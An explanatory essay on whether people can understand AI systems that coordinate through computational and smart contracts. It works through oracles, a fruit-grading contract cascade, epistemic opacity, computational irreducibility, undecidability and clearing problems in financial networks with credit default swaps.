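# Can people understand AI systems that coordinate through automated contracts?

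## What are computational contracts, and what would it mean to understand them?

A computational contract is an agreement written as a program, so that a machine can interpret its terms and often carry them out. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the Wolfram Language, uses the term for a wide range of things, from stock options to the rules in a computer's firewall. He expects AI systems to deal with one another largely through such contracts. If he is right, people will live among many agreements that run without human involvement, and it will matter how much of them anyone can understand and what understanding them would mean.

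Ordinary contracts already have much of the structure of a program, as Wolfram pointed out in *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016). The opening clauses mostly state facts and definitions. The operative clauses require somebody to do something, often depending on the answer to a question, such as whether the goods arrived. The simplest translate into conditions of the form "if X, then Y". Some are formulas that calculate one amount from another, and some repeat, like an instruction to pay a sum every month until the debt is gone. Bonds and options already consist of little more than such clauses. Tax and insurance calculations almost universally run on "rules engines", software built from if-then rules and formulas.

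A program is more precise than legal prose, and software can analyze it or carry it out. In *Computational Law in the Digital Age*, the legal scholar Jerrold Soh (2025) describes software that checks a contract for inconsistencies, simulates the consequences of a breach, or pays the contract sum once an agreed event has happened.

### How a smart contract runs

A smart contract is a computational contract that executes automatically, usually on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers keep. According to Agoric's encyclopedia entry *Smart Contracts*, these computers all run the contract's code and compare their results, so it is expensive to change the reported result by bribing or censoring their owners.

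Ethereum is one such blockchain. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a contract as code and stored data at a fixed address. The contract can hold money, and no user controls it once it is on the network. A user triggers one of its functions by sending a transaction, and the code runs as written. By default, nobody can delete the contract or reverse a transaction with it. A contract can also call other contracts or create new ones.

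The page's teaching example is a cupcake vending machine, about thirty lines long. The machine starts with 100 cupcakes. Its purchase function checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain, then moves that number from the machine's stock to the buyer's. Only the owner can refill the machine. Anyone who can program will follow this in a minute or two, but it takes a second look to notice that no line returns change to a buyer who overpays and that no function lets the owner withdraw the ether, which would stay in the contract. These omissions hardly matter in a teaching example, but they show that a reader can follow every line of a short program and still miss one of its consequences.

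Blockchains are designed so that the programs on them cannot look anything up in the outside world. In *Oracles*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, Patrick Collins explains that every computer on the network has to reach the same result from the same transaction. If the computers each fetched the current dollar price of ether, they could easily get different figures and disagree about what the contract had done.

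An oracle, a source of information about events outside the blockchain, avoids the problem by fetching the answer once and storing it where every computer reads the same thing. The contract sends its question to an oracle contract on the blockchain, which records the question in a log. Programs outside the blockchain monitor that log, look up the answer and send it back in a transaction. In the sample code that Collins reproduces, the contract can use three such programs and accepts an answer once two of them return the same one.

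All this ensures that everyone processes the same answer, but the answer may still be false. This is part of the "oracle problem". For example, a crop-insurance contract that pays out in a drought will also pay out if a broken rain gauge wrongly records no rain and the oracle passes the reading on.

### The wider idea, and a forecast

Wolfram's computational contract is broader than the smart contract in two ways. In 2016 he distinguished them by execution. A computational contract only has to be expressible as a program, while a smart contract must also run by itself. A program that checks whether a supplier kept its promises, and leaves the rest to people, would count as a computational contract. In *A World Run with Code* (2019), he stressed subject matter instead, arguing that typical blockchain contracts move cryptocurrency, whereas computational contracts can involve sensors, machinery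 and questions of human judgement.

That second contrast is weaker than it sounds, since an oracle gives a blockchain contract much the same reach. Not everyone ties smart contracts to blockchains, either. The definition in the European Union's Data Act of 2023, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Smart contract* reproduces, doesn't mention blockchains and covers any program for the "automated execution of an agreement or part thereof" that keeps its records intact and in order.

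Some contract terms depend on judgement. A GPS trace can show whether a truck reached the warehouse, but no simple sensor can determine whether a piece of fruit deserves the label "Fancy Grade", although an expert can tell from a few photographs. In 2016, Wolfram suggested training a neural network on many examples of fruit that did and did not make the grade. Two parties could then agree that a certain answer from the network would trigger a certain payment. He recognised that the parties could no longer read everything in the contract, as they normally can, because the decisive part would consist of millions of numerical weights that were set in training and that nobody chose individually.

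Soh proposes a more cautious use of the same technique. He would have a machine-learning model give a quick, approximate answer to a vague legal question, such as whether a party made "reasonable efforts", so that software developers could keep working while the lawyers deliberate. He says the model should not replace the lawyers.

Wolfram went much further in 2019, telling a blockchain conference that computers would increasingly deal with each other on their own, and that once some fact about the world was established there would be "cascades of computational contracts executing". He thought such contracts would end up running the world and would serve, in effect, as the laws of an "AI civilization". He gave no date or measurements for this forecast, and in early 2025 Soh still described computational law systems as far from mainstream. The mechanism for a cascade does exist, though, because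 one contract's payment can trigger another contract. AI systems may also come to write the contracts as well as act under them.

### A shipment of fruit

Three contracts are enough to show a small cascade. The contracts and sums in this example are invented, though the idea of using fruit comes from Wolfram. The example leaves out interest, fees and insurance premiums.

Contract A is a sale. A buyer has put money into it, and it pays a fruit grower $100,000 if a neural network grades the shipment "Fancy" and $60,000 if not. Contract B is a loan. A lender has advanced the grower $80,000, and B repays the lender from A's payment before the grower gets anything. If A's payment falls short, the grower owes nothing more. Contract C is insurance that covers the lender for a shortfall of up to $20,000.

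The network would probably run outside the blockchain. The February 2025 version of *Introduction to smart contracts* gave the maximum size of a contract as 24 kilobytes, which is too small to hold millions of weights. So an oracle would run the network on photographs of the shipment and report only "Fancy" or "not Fancy", and the rest of the contract would depend on that report.

| | "Fancy" | "Not Fancy" |
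|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays through A | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Lender collects through B | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurer pays the lender through C | $0 | $20,000 |
| Grower receives from the sale | $20,000 | $0 |
| Grower's total, including the earlier loan | $100,000 | $80,000 |

If contract A pays an amount *p*, the lender collects the smaller of *p* and $80,000, the grower gets anything above $80,000, and the insurer covers any shortfall below $80,000, up to $20,000. The lower grade saves the buyer $40,000. Half of that comes from the grower and half from the insurer, who may never have seen the fruit or read contract A, while the lender receives the same total as before.

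### Six meanings of "understand"

Suppose the network returns "not Fancy", and the grower, who thought the fruit was excellent, wants to understand what happened. "Understand" could mean several different things here.

The most literal kind of understanding is tracing, which means following every step from input to output. Tracing the three contracts takes a few minutes and some subtraction. An engineer could trace the network too, since, as Wolfram grants, it is possible in principle to measure everything inside it. But the result would be an enormous list of multiplications and additions. A grower who read it all would know that the computer had done its arithmetic correctly, but would learn nothing about the fruit.

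Prediction means knowing the outcome before the system produces it. Anyone who has the three contracts and knows the grade can predict every payment. Someone who has only the photographs must first predict the grade. Wolfram thought that predicting the grade was most likely a case of computational irreducibility, his term for a process whose outcome nobody can find much faster than by running it. A fruit trader who had watched the network grade a thousand shipments might still guess the next grade fairly well without tracing the computation through its weights.

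The grower probably most wants a short explanation of the grade, for example that the network gave the lower one because a third of the apples had brown marks. A person can use such an explanation because it leaves out almost everything that happened. But it can be plausible and still false, if the network was responding to something else in the pictures. In 2016, Wolfram saw no reason to expect that an understandable explanation of a particular decision would ever be available. He also raised the objection that nobody can follow a human fruit inspector's thoughts either. He answered that the network is much faster, can be made repeatable, and allows systematic tests for a suspected bias, which are real advantages but don't explain its decisions.

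The lender, by contrast, needs a guarantee that the loan will never lose money. There are two cases to check. A $100,000 sale covers the loan, and after a $60,000 sale the insurer covers the $20,000 shortfall, so the lender gets $80,000 either way. This holds however the network grades the fruit, so the lender doesn't need to understand how the network works. It does assume that the oracle reports one of the two grades, that the buyer's money is in contract A, and that the insurer can pay. A small change in the terms can also break the guarantee. If the price for ordinary fruit were $55,000, the lender could lose $5,000.

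Wolfram had this kind of question in mind when he wrote about formally determining whether a contract could ever lead to a given outcome. He added that no finite procedure can answer every such question for every program, but he suspected that many of the questions people naturally ask about contracts would be manageable. Ten years later, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, he made the related point that some properties of a program can be provable even when its overall behaviour is unpredictable. The lender's guarantee is a very small example of such a property.

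The insurer, who lost $20,000, might also ask which part caused the loss. One way to find out is to change one thing, hold the others fixed and see whether the loss disappears. It does if the grade is changed to "Fancy", but it also does if the grade stays the same and the loan is reduced to $60,000. By this test, the size of the loan is as much a cause as the grade. The cause may also lie outside the contracts. Perhaps a lamp in the packing shed had failed and the photographs came out dark. Someone could establish that by taking new photographs in good light and running the network again, without learning how the network tells good fruit from bad.

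Finally, the grower may want to contest the grade. An independent inspector's finding that the fruit is "Fancy" would give the grower good grounds for complaint, even without much insight into the network. The grower would also need to know that a network made the decision and have someone to complain to who can change the result. Payments on Ethereum are irreversible, so a correction requires a new payment, which someone must have provided for in advance. The correction would also have to undo the whole cascade of payments. With the right grade, the buyer owes another $40,000, of which $20,000 should go to the grower and $20,000 to the insurer, and the insurer is not a party to contract A.

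A person can have almost any combination of these abilities. The lender has a guarantee but no explanation, while the trader can predict the system's behavior but can't trace it. A claim that people can or cannot understand such a system is therefore hard to assess without knowing which people and which ability it refers to.

### Epistemic opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of them.

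The weaker definition of opacity covers a grower who has not yet read contract B but could understand it after an hour with the text. The stronger definition is meant for computations so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, but a network with millions of weights also seems to fit the stronger definition.

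Much depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys observes that one mathematician may consider a step in a proof part of its justification while another finds it too trivial to count. Something similar seems true in the fruit example. The weights are irrelevant to the lender's guarantee but may matter a great deal to a grower who doubts the grade, so the same system can be opaque to one party and clear enough to another.

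Later writers have revised the definition in different ways. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the fruit example better than a yes-or-no definition. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not arise from the observer's limitations. If he is right, better training for the grower or a larger team of engineers would leave some of the opacity in place.

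Scientists run many simulations because they have no formula that solves the equations directly. Humphreys writes that if a mathematician found such a formula, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. The long computation would be no easier to read, but nobody would need it. Whether people can understand computational contracts therefore depends a good deal on whether similar shortcuts exist for them.

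## If every rule is written down, why can the results be hard to foresee?

Wolfram doubts that people will often find shortcuts for predicting what computational contracts will do, because he thinks most programs with interesting behaviour have none. A program's text determines what it will do in every case, but a person may still have to run it to find out.

### From a simple rule to endless patches

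Wolfram's argument in his 2019 talk begins with elementary cellular automata, which are among the smallest programs there are. Each is a row of black and white cells with a rule that determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

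Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows like this:

```
        1
       111
      11001
     1101111
    110010001
```

Anyone can check these rows by hand. After a few hundred rows, the left side shows some regularity, but much of the pattern looks random. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the centre column did not start repeating in the first billion steps and was almost evenly split, with 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones.

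Wolfram concluded from many experiments like this that all programs whose behaviour is not obviously simple do equally sophisticated computations. He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He thinks that many very simple programs are *universal*, meaning that they could carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting state.

Wolfram argues that computational irreducibility follows from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. A predictor, he says, would have to be more sophisticated than a system to find out what it will do before it does it. If the principle is true, no brain or computer is more sophisticated than the system, so the only general method is to run the system and watch.

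Rule 150 is an example of a rule with a shortcut. It makes a cell black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. Wolfram gives a formula for the column next to the centre, in which the *n*th cell is black if *n*, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. A million in binary has twenty digits and ends in six zeros, so the millionth cell is white. Running the rule to get there would take about a trillion cell updates. Rule 30 differs from rule 150 by one algebraic term. For cells *p*, *q* and *r*, rule 150 is *p* + *q* + *r* and rule 30 is *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr*, keeping only whether each sum is odd or even. Wolfram has tried statistical tests and neural networks on rule 30's centre column and has found no shortcut.

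Wolfram's argument ends with rules that people write for a purpose, including the "constitution" he expected people to want for AI systems. If the writers cannot foresee all the consequences of their rules, some cases will go against what they intended. They can add a rule for each one, but the enlarged set is another program with unforeseen cases of its own. Wolfram expected "an infinite hierarchy of patches", as in human law, and concluded that a short and complete constitution for AI is theoretically impossible.

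### Machines that almost add one

In July 2026, Wolfram illustrated this argument with very small Turing machines. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The head is always in one of a few internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table gives what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. With three states and two symbols, the whole program is a table of six entries.

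Wolfram wrote a number *n* on the tape in binary, started the machine, and read off the result once the head had moved further right than its starting point. One three-state machine turned 0 into 1, 1 into 2, and so on up to 6. It appeared to compute *n* + 1. For 7 it gave 9. He found similar surprises in other machines:

| What the machine seems to do | First exception |
|---|---|
| Add 1 (three states) | 7 gives 9 |
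| Add 1 (another machine with three states) | 15 gives 20 |
| Add 1 (four states) | 63 gives 72 |
| Give only even numbers | 32 gives 9 |
| Stop with an answer | At 42 it spreads along the tape for ever |
| Stop with an answer | At 151 it enters an infinite loop |

The first error occurs at 7, which is 111 in binary. Adding one means carrying a digit past all the ones at the end of the number. Most of the correct machines do this while moving left, then return to the right without changing anything. When the number ends in three ones, the faulty machine makes extra moves on its way back and writes wrong digits, so it fails at 7, 15, 23 and every eighth number after that.

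The machine followed its six entries exactly, so in one sense it made no mistake. The 9 is a bug only relative to the specification "*n* + 1", which somebody has to state separately. Similarly, a contract can execute every line as written and still produce a result that neither party intended.

A tester who tried every number from 0 to 62 on the four-state machine would get 63 correct answers and wrongly conclude that the machine always works. Random tests do better against some faults. The machine that fails on every eighth number would pass fifty random tests only about once in 800 attempts. But if a program fails on one input in a million, a million random tests still have a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault, and Wolfram argues that there is no limit to how rare a bug can be.

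Someone who knows how a program works can choose better tests. The machines that almost add one tend to fail first at numbers written in binary as all ones, such as 15 and 63, and a programmer thinking about carried digits would try those early. With contracts, other people may also be looking for failures. If someone earns more from a result of 72 than from the correct 64, they have a reason to search for the input 63, however rarely it would turn up by chance.

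Proofs can also show what a machine does. Wolfram counted 17 two-state machines that compute *n* + 1 for every input, sorted them into three classes, and produced a proof for each class. With a zero in front if necessary, every binary number ends in a 0 followed by *m* ones, where *m* can be zero. Adding one turns that ending into a 1 followed by *m* zeros, so 0111 (seven) becomes 1000 (eight). The proof therefore only has to show that the machine makes this replacement for every *m*. It does so by mathematical induction, showing that the claim holds for the smallest *m* and that whenever it holds for one *m*, it also holds for the next.

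This finite argument covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. Wolfram also found the proofs manageable for the 8,934 correct three-state machines. He expects proofs for larger machines to eventually become arbitrarily long.

### What no checker can do

Two theorems limit how well a program can check other programs for faults. The first concerns the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case.

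To prove this, suppose that such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program, T, that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the result is yes, T goes into an endless loop. If the result is no, T stops. When T is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if the checker's result is that it will stop, and stops if the result is that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

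Rice's theorem extends the result to almost everything else one might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property depends on what a program computes rather than on its text, and some programs have it and others don't, then no checker can decide correctly for every program whether the program has that property.

Computing *n* + 1 is such a property, and no checker can detect it in general. Given any program P and any input *x*, we can write a new program that runs P on *x*, ignores the result, and then returns its own input plus one. The new program computes *n* + 1 if P stops on *x*, and otherwise never stops. A checker for "computes *n* + 1" would therefore also solve the halting problem.

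Both theorems are about a single method that must give the right answer for every program. They don't prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program, as Wolfram did with his 17 machines. They also don't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or a contract language in which troublesome programs can't be written.

### A limit on every transaction

The theorems also depend on computations that can run forever, which Ethereum does not allow. It charges a fee, in units of "gas", for every step. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit, and if the gas runs out, the network stops the computation and undoes its changes, though the sender still pays for the work.

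Every transaction therefore stops within its budget. Anyone can find out what a particular transaction would do in the current state of the blockchain by running it on a copy, so undecidability doesn't make this kind of question unanswerable.

It is harder to know whether *any* transaction could have an unwanted effect. Suppose a function takes one 256-bit number, the standard size on Ethereum. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need more than 10⁶⁰ years. A given contract may allow a faster method, but this isn't guaranteed. Questions like "is there an input that leads to this result?" typically belong to the class NP, in which a proposed answer is quick to check but may be very slow to find. Wolfram points out that one can construct a cellular automaton for which finding a starting row that leads to a given result is as hard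 as any problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it.

A contract also keeps its stored data between transactions. Each transaction starts from the data the last one left, so a long enough series can carry out a computation that exceeds the budget of any single transaction. The lender in the fruit example wants to know how the contract will behave over the whole life of the loan. An Ethereum contract has finite storage, so an exhaustive search could answer this in principle, but there are far too many possible states to search in practice.

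The budget thus turns an impossibility into a cost, which depends on the contract. For the fruit loan there were two cases to check.

### How much of the argument is proved?

Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem are proven, but much of Wolfram's own argument is conjecture, and he is not always equally careful about this. In the May 2019 talk, he named rule 30 as an example of a universal program. That October, when he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about rule 30, he wrote that his principle "strongly suggests" that it is universal, but that he had no obvious way to prove it.

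Rule 110 is the one that mathematicians have proved universal, along with three other rules that are simple transformations of it. The proof assembles a known universal system from the regular moving structures that rule 110 produces. Rule 30 has no such visible structures. *What Is Ruliology?* (Wolfram, 2026) cites the universality of rule 110 and of a Turing machine with two states and three colours as evidence for the Principle of Computational Equivalence. These examples show how little a universal computer needs, but they don't establish a claim about all programs whose behaviour is not obviously simple, a class that has no precise definition.

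Universality also doesn't make every computation irreducible, because a universal system can do easy computations in a roundabout way as well as hard ones. A laptop, which is universal apart from its finite memory, can add up the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one, but anyone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can get the answer without waiting for it. Wolfram himself notes that we can't infer from universality how a system will behave from a particular starting state, or how long a particular result will take to compute.

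Running rule 30 for *n* steps takes about *n*² cell updates. One of his prize questions is whether a shortcut could find the *n*th cell of the centre column with effort that grows more slowly than *n*. He strongly suspects not, but a proof would have to exclude every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

Recent results on the centre column are modest by comparison. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that the column never settles permanently on one colour, but leaves open whether it eventually alternates between black and white or repeats a longer pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers one narrow kind of shortcut, a finite automaton (a device with a fixed number of internal states) that reads the binary digits of *n* from last to first and returns the *n*th cell. It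 shows that any such automaton would need at least 8,191 states. The paper does not claim to answer any of the prize questions.

Irreducibility is still real. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems a computer can solve in a given time can't be solved substantially faster. But they usually can't prove, for a particular program that interests them, that no other program does the same job substantially faster. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), Wolfram gets around this by running every Turing machine up to a certain size to see which one computes a function fastest. The limits he finds are definite, but only for machines up to that size, and a larger one might still be faster.

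Usually, we can say only that nobody has found a shortcut for predicting a computational contract's results. The lack of a known shortcut may be enough to make the contract opaque to its parties today, but it doesn't prove that they can never find one.

### Predictable in outline

Even if a system is irreducible, it may still be possible to predict something useful about it, because most people who ask about a system don't want to know its complete state.

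Two physicists tested this on the 256 elementary rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and looked for ways to summarise each block as one coarse cell. The summary had to be exact. Running the original rule for *N* steps and then summarising had to give the same row as summarising first and then running a coarser rule for one step. If P is the summary, *f* the original rule and *g* the coarse one, the condition for any three neighbouring blocks is

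P(*f*ᴺ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *g*(P(*x*₁), P(*x*₂), P(*x*₃)).

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but they can be summarised by treating each block of three cells as one coarse cell, which is black only if all three cells are black. Every three steps, the coarse cells update by rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. We can therefore predict, without tracking the surrounding cells, that a black stretch of exactly five blocks, or 15 cells, will shrink to three blocks after three steps and one block after six, and will be gone after nine.

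Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30 (Wolfram's favourite example), 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. In the longer *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that they had failed for lack of computing power, since even for the simplest kind of summary they had been able to search only blocks of up to four cells. They also conjectured, from numerical experiments, that almost all cellular automata have a summary at a large enough scale, but they couldn't prove it.

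The figure of 240 is less impressive than it looks, because some summaries contain very little. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row, so a summary that marks only this sequence is blank from the first step on. Israeli and Goldenfeld rightly call this trivial as a description of rule 110. But like the lender's guarantee, it rules out a certain outcome, and it does so for a universal system.

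They found a richer case in a universal automaton with 14 colours, after filling in the parts of the rule table its designers had left open. A four-colour summary of this automaton tracks three kinds of lasting structure and omits the more complicated activity.

Finding a summary can also take a lot of computation. For blocks of N cells, the number of candidates grows as 2 to the power 2ᴺ. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, estimate that trying them all for blocks of seven would take about 10²⁷ years. Their program completed the search on a laptop by ruling out large groups of candidates at once. It found 56 new cases in which one elementary rule summarises another, all with blocks of five or six cells. They leave open how to prove that there are no others.

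For contracts, the more serious limitation is that people can't freely choose what will be predictable. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, the system determines which summaries are valid, and the observer can choose only among those. A physicist may be content with whichever large-scale pattern follows a simple rule, but a grower who wants to know about one payment can't just switch to an easier question.

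The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale feature of a system *weakly emergent* if the rules for the parts and their starting state determine it completely, but people can derive it only by simulation. The shrinking black stretch in rule 146 doesn't qualify, because people can use rule 128 to predict it without simulating the individual cells. The colour of the billionth cell in rule 30's centre column may well qualify, but that depends on whether there is a shortcut for computing it, which is an open question. The same system can have some features that people can derive in a few lines and others that they can find only by running a simulation.

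### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram accepts much of this. He thinks every irreducible system contains *pockets of reducibility*, features that people can predict or prove without running the whole system. In rule 73, for example, a single black cell produces a complicated pattern in which black cells occur only in blocks of odd length.

An example Wolfram published in July 2026 comes closer to what a party to a contract might need. He looked for cellular automata that turn a block of *n* coloured cells into a block of 2*n*. In one of them, the cells first go through a long, disorderly process, and the time it takes varies irregularly with *n*. Wolfram could still show that it succeeds for every *n*. The pattern has a boundary that either stays where it is or moves left, so the disorder can't spread. The boundary could stop advancing for good only if the activity inside it died out completely,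 which never happens under rule 122, the rule those cells follow. So the pattern must eventually settle.

Another automaton in the same essay looks much the same and has doubled every input up to 100,000, but Wolfram has no proof that it always will. He can't tell from the pictures whether he has missed a proof or whether the automaton fails on some larger input.

These examples lend some support to his 2016 suggestion that many questions about contracts would be manageable, though they don't show how many. In 2026 he was more pessimistic about programs in general. He asked what the point of running a program would be if people could completely foresee what it will do. He thinks that any program worth running has parts that nobody can foresee, and that a program with some such parts tends to have many.

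This description fits contracts badly, though it may be fair for programs that people run to discover something. The lender knows beforehand that the loan contract will pass on the first $80,000 of the sale price, and still wants it to run, because its purpose is to move the money. Even the machines that add one are counterexamples of a sort, since a person can know for certain that a machine will return *n* + 1 and still find it useful to have the machine do the sum.

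Wolfram's machines also come from exhaustive lists of all possible rule tables, whereas people write contracts for a purpose and usually in languages that suit it. He agrees that this matters and recommends languages, including one he sells, whose basic operations correspond to things people want done. Many actual failures have simpler causes. The cupcake machine that gives no change is short and entirely predictable, but its author left something out.

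Irreducibility becomes a more serious problem when a contract must decide something its parties have no simple rule for, such as whether the fruit in a photograph is "Fancy".

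## What becomes harder when many contracts are linked?

Twenty contracts that can each be in ten states have 10²⁰ possible combined states. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all, or about 30,000 years with one more contract.

If the contracts are unrelated, this number doesn't matter, because someone can check each contract separately and finish after 200 states. A reader may have to consider the combinations only when contracts are linked, and the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of link. Some networks of a hundred parties are easy to work out, while a network of four can have no consistent outcome.

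### Ten growers, one neural network

The fruit example had one grower, one lender and one insurer. Now suppose ten growers each sell a shipment on the same terms, ten lenders finance them, and contract C insures all ten lenders from a $100,000 reserve. A low grade still leaves a lender $20,000 short, so the reserve can cover five low grades. If all ten shipments get the low grade, the lenders will claim $200,000.

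How serious this is depends on how the grades are related. Suppose each shipment has one chance in ten of a low grade. If the grades are independent, six or more of the ten will be low about once in 6,800 seasons. But if the same neural network grades every shipment, several low grades may occur in the same season, for example because an update has made the network stricter about brown marks. If all ten grades always agree, the reserve runs out one season in ten.

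A reader can't see the danger in any single contract. Contract C shows that the reserve is smaller than the total cover, but that is normal for insurance. Each sale contract names the network that will grade one shipment, so only someone who compares all ten will notice that they name the same network. A lender who checked only one sale, one loan and the insurance would go through the same two cases as before and find the loan safe, because those cases assume the insurer can pay.

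The check is easy for someone who has all the contracts. The ten grades can come out in 1,024 ways, but the effect on the reserve depends only on how many are low, which leaves eleven cases. Whoever writes contract C also has to decide what happens when the reserve can't cover every claim. If C splits the reserve equally among ten claims, each lender loses $10,000. If C pays claims in the order they reach the blockchain, the first five lenders lose nothing and the other five lose $20,000 each.

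### Why ordinary debts are easy to untangle

In the fruit example, money flows in one direction, from the buyer and the insurer towards the lenders and growers. When debts run in circles, it is harder to see who can pay. *Default Ambiguity* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2020) quotes Joseph Stiglitz, who was chief economist of the World Bank during the East Asian crisis of the 1990s. He recalled that every firm owed money to every other firm. Whether a firm was bankrupt depended on payments from others that might be bankrupt themselves, so nobody could tell which firms were bankrupt, and it took years to sort out.

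In what economists call the clearing problem, we know what each party owns and owes, and must work out who defaults and what share of its debts each defaulting party can pay. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, proved that a solution always exists if the parties have only ordinary debts to each other, and that under mild conditions there is only one. They assume that everyone pays at the same moment, that those who can pay in full do so, and that a defaulting party divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each of them.

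They also gave an efficient method for finding the answer. It first calculates what everyone would receive if nobody defaulted, and marks the parties that still couldn't pay. Then it recalculates the payments with those parties in default and marks any others that now can't pay, repeating this until there are no new defaults. An extra default can only reduce what the others receive, so the method never has to remove a mark. With 100 banks it finishes after at most 100 rounds, although there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of defaulting banks.

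A huge number of combinations therefore does not prove that a network is hard to understand. The method can skip nearly all of them because ordinary debts are *monotone*, meaning that a loss for one party never benefits another. *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) gives efficient methods for a much wider class of monotone contracts, including cases where bankruptcy itself destroys some of the money.

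### A swap with no consistent outcome

Some contracts benefit one party when another does badly. In a credit default swap, the seller pays the holder if a third party defaults, and the payment grows with the share of its debts that the third party fails to pay. Schuldenzucker and colleagues show that adding such swaps to a network of debts can leave the clearing problem with no solution.

Their smallest example has four companies. The following version uses their numbers, in millions of dollars:

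- A owes D $1 million.
- B owes A $2 million.
- C has sold B a swap on A. It pays $6 million multiplied by the share of A's debt that A fails to pay.
- C has plenty of money, but A and B have only what the others pay them.
- A company that defaults loses half of its incoming payments to the costs of bankruptcy.

Suppose that A pays D in full. The swap then pays nothing, so B has no money to pay A, and A can't pay D. Suppose instead that A defaults. Because of the bankruptcy costs, A pays at most half of its debt, so the swap pays B at least $3 million. B can then pay A the $2 million it owes, which is more than enough for A to pay D. Either assumption about A leads to its opposite, rather like the halting proof, in which a program stops only if the checker predicts that it won't.

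None of the contracts is strange or hard to read. B could have borrowed from A, later bet on A's failure, and then lost its other assets in the same crisis that hit A. Schuldenzucker and colleagues point out that none of the companies would have noticed the problem from its own books.

If bankruptcy cost nothing, there would be a consistent answer in which A pays six sevenths of its debt. The swap would pay B one seventh of $6 million, or about $857,000. B would pass that money to A, and A would pass it to D. Bankruptcy costs rule out this answer, because a company that is even slightly short of money loses half of what it has received.

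A computer that settles contracts one at a time will always reach some result, but in this network the result depends on where it starts:

| Debt settled first | A ends with | B ends with | D receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's debt to D | $2 million | $4 million | $0 |
| B's debt to A | $0 | $6 million | $0 |

In the first row, A defaults because it has no money yet, then receives $2 million too late for D. Blockchains also process transactions one after another, so they would produce one of these results without any sign of a problem. Schuldenzucker and colleagues warn that settling in sequence makes the outcome arbitrary and gives the parties a reason to manipulate the order.

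In another example network, A and B each hold a credit default swap on the other. When bankruptcy is costly, there are two consistent outcomes, one in which A fails and one in which B fails, and each company prefers the other's failure. In the real swap market, a committee made up mostly of dealers decides whether a default has occurred, and A and B could both be on it.

### When clearing becomes intractable

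In larger networks, even finding out whether a consistent answer exists may be infeasible. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017), in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, prove that this question is NP-complete when there are bankruptcy costs, even if small errors in the payments are acceptable.

The proof uses banks as parts of a computer. A bank that can pay nearly all its debts stands for "true", and one that can pay almost nothing stands for "false". A few debts and swaps can act as a NAND gate, a component whose output is false only if both inputs are true. NAND gates can form any logical circuit, so a fast method for clearing every such network would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

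Without bankruptcy costs, an answer always exists, but finding even an approximate one is still hard. The problem is as hard as any in PPAD, a class of problems that always have an answer but for which nobody knows a fast general method of finding it. Even finding out which banks default is hard, without calculating the exact payments.

Schuldenzucker and colleagues trace the difficulty to "naked" swaps, whose holders don't own a matching amount of the third party's debt. A holder that owns the matching debt loses on the debt what it gains on the swap, so it never benefits from a default. If the rules allow only these "covered" swaps, an answer always exists, and a simple method can approximate it to any desired accuracy in a reasonable time. But routing every contract through a central clearing house doesn't guarantee that an answer exists.

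The fruit lenders' insurance is covered, because each has lent the money it insures. If strangers could buy the same insurance on growers they had never lent to, their swaps would be naked, and the contracts might form a network of the harder kind. A covered swap and a naked one can have the same text, so telling them apart requires checking the holder's other contracts. A rule against naked swaps would therefore have to use information from outside the swap, for example by requiring proof of a loss before payment.

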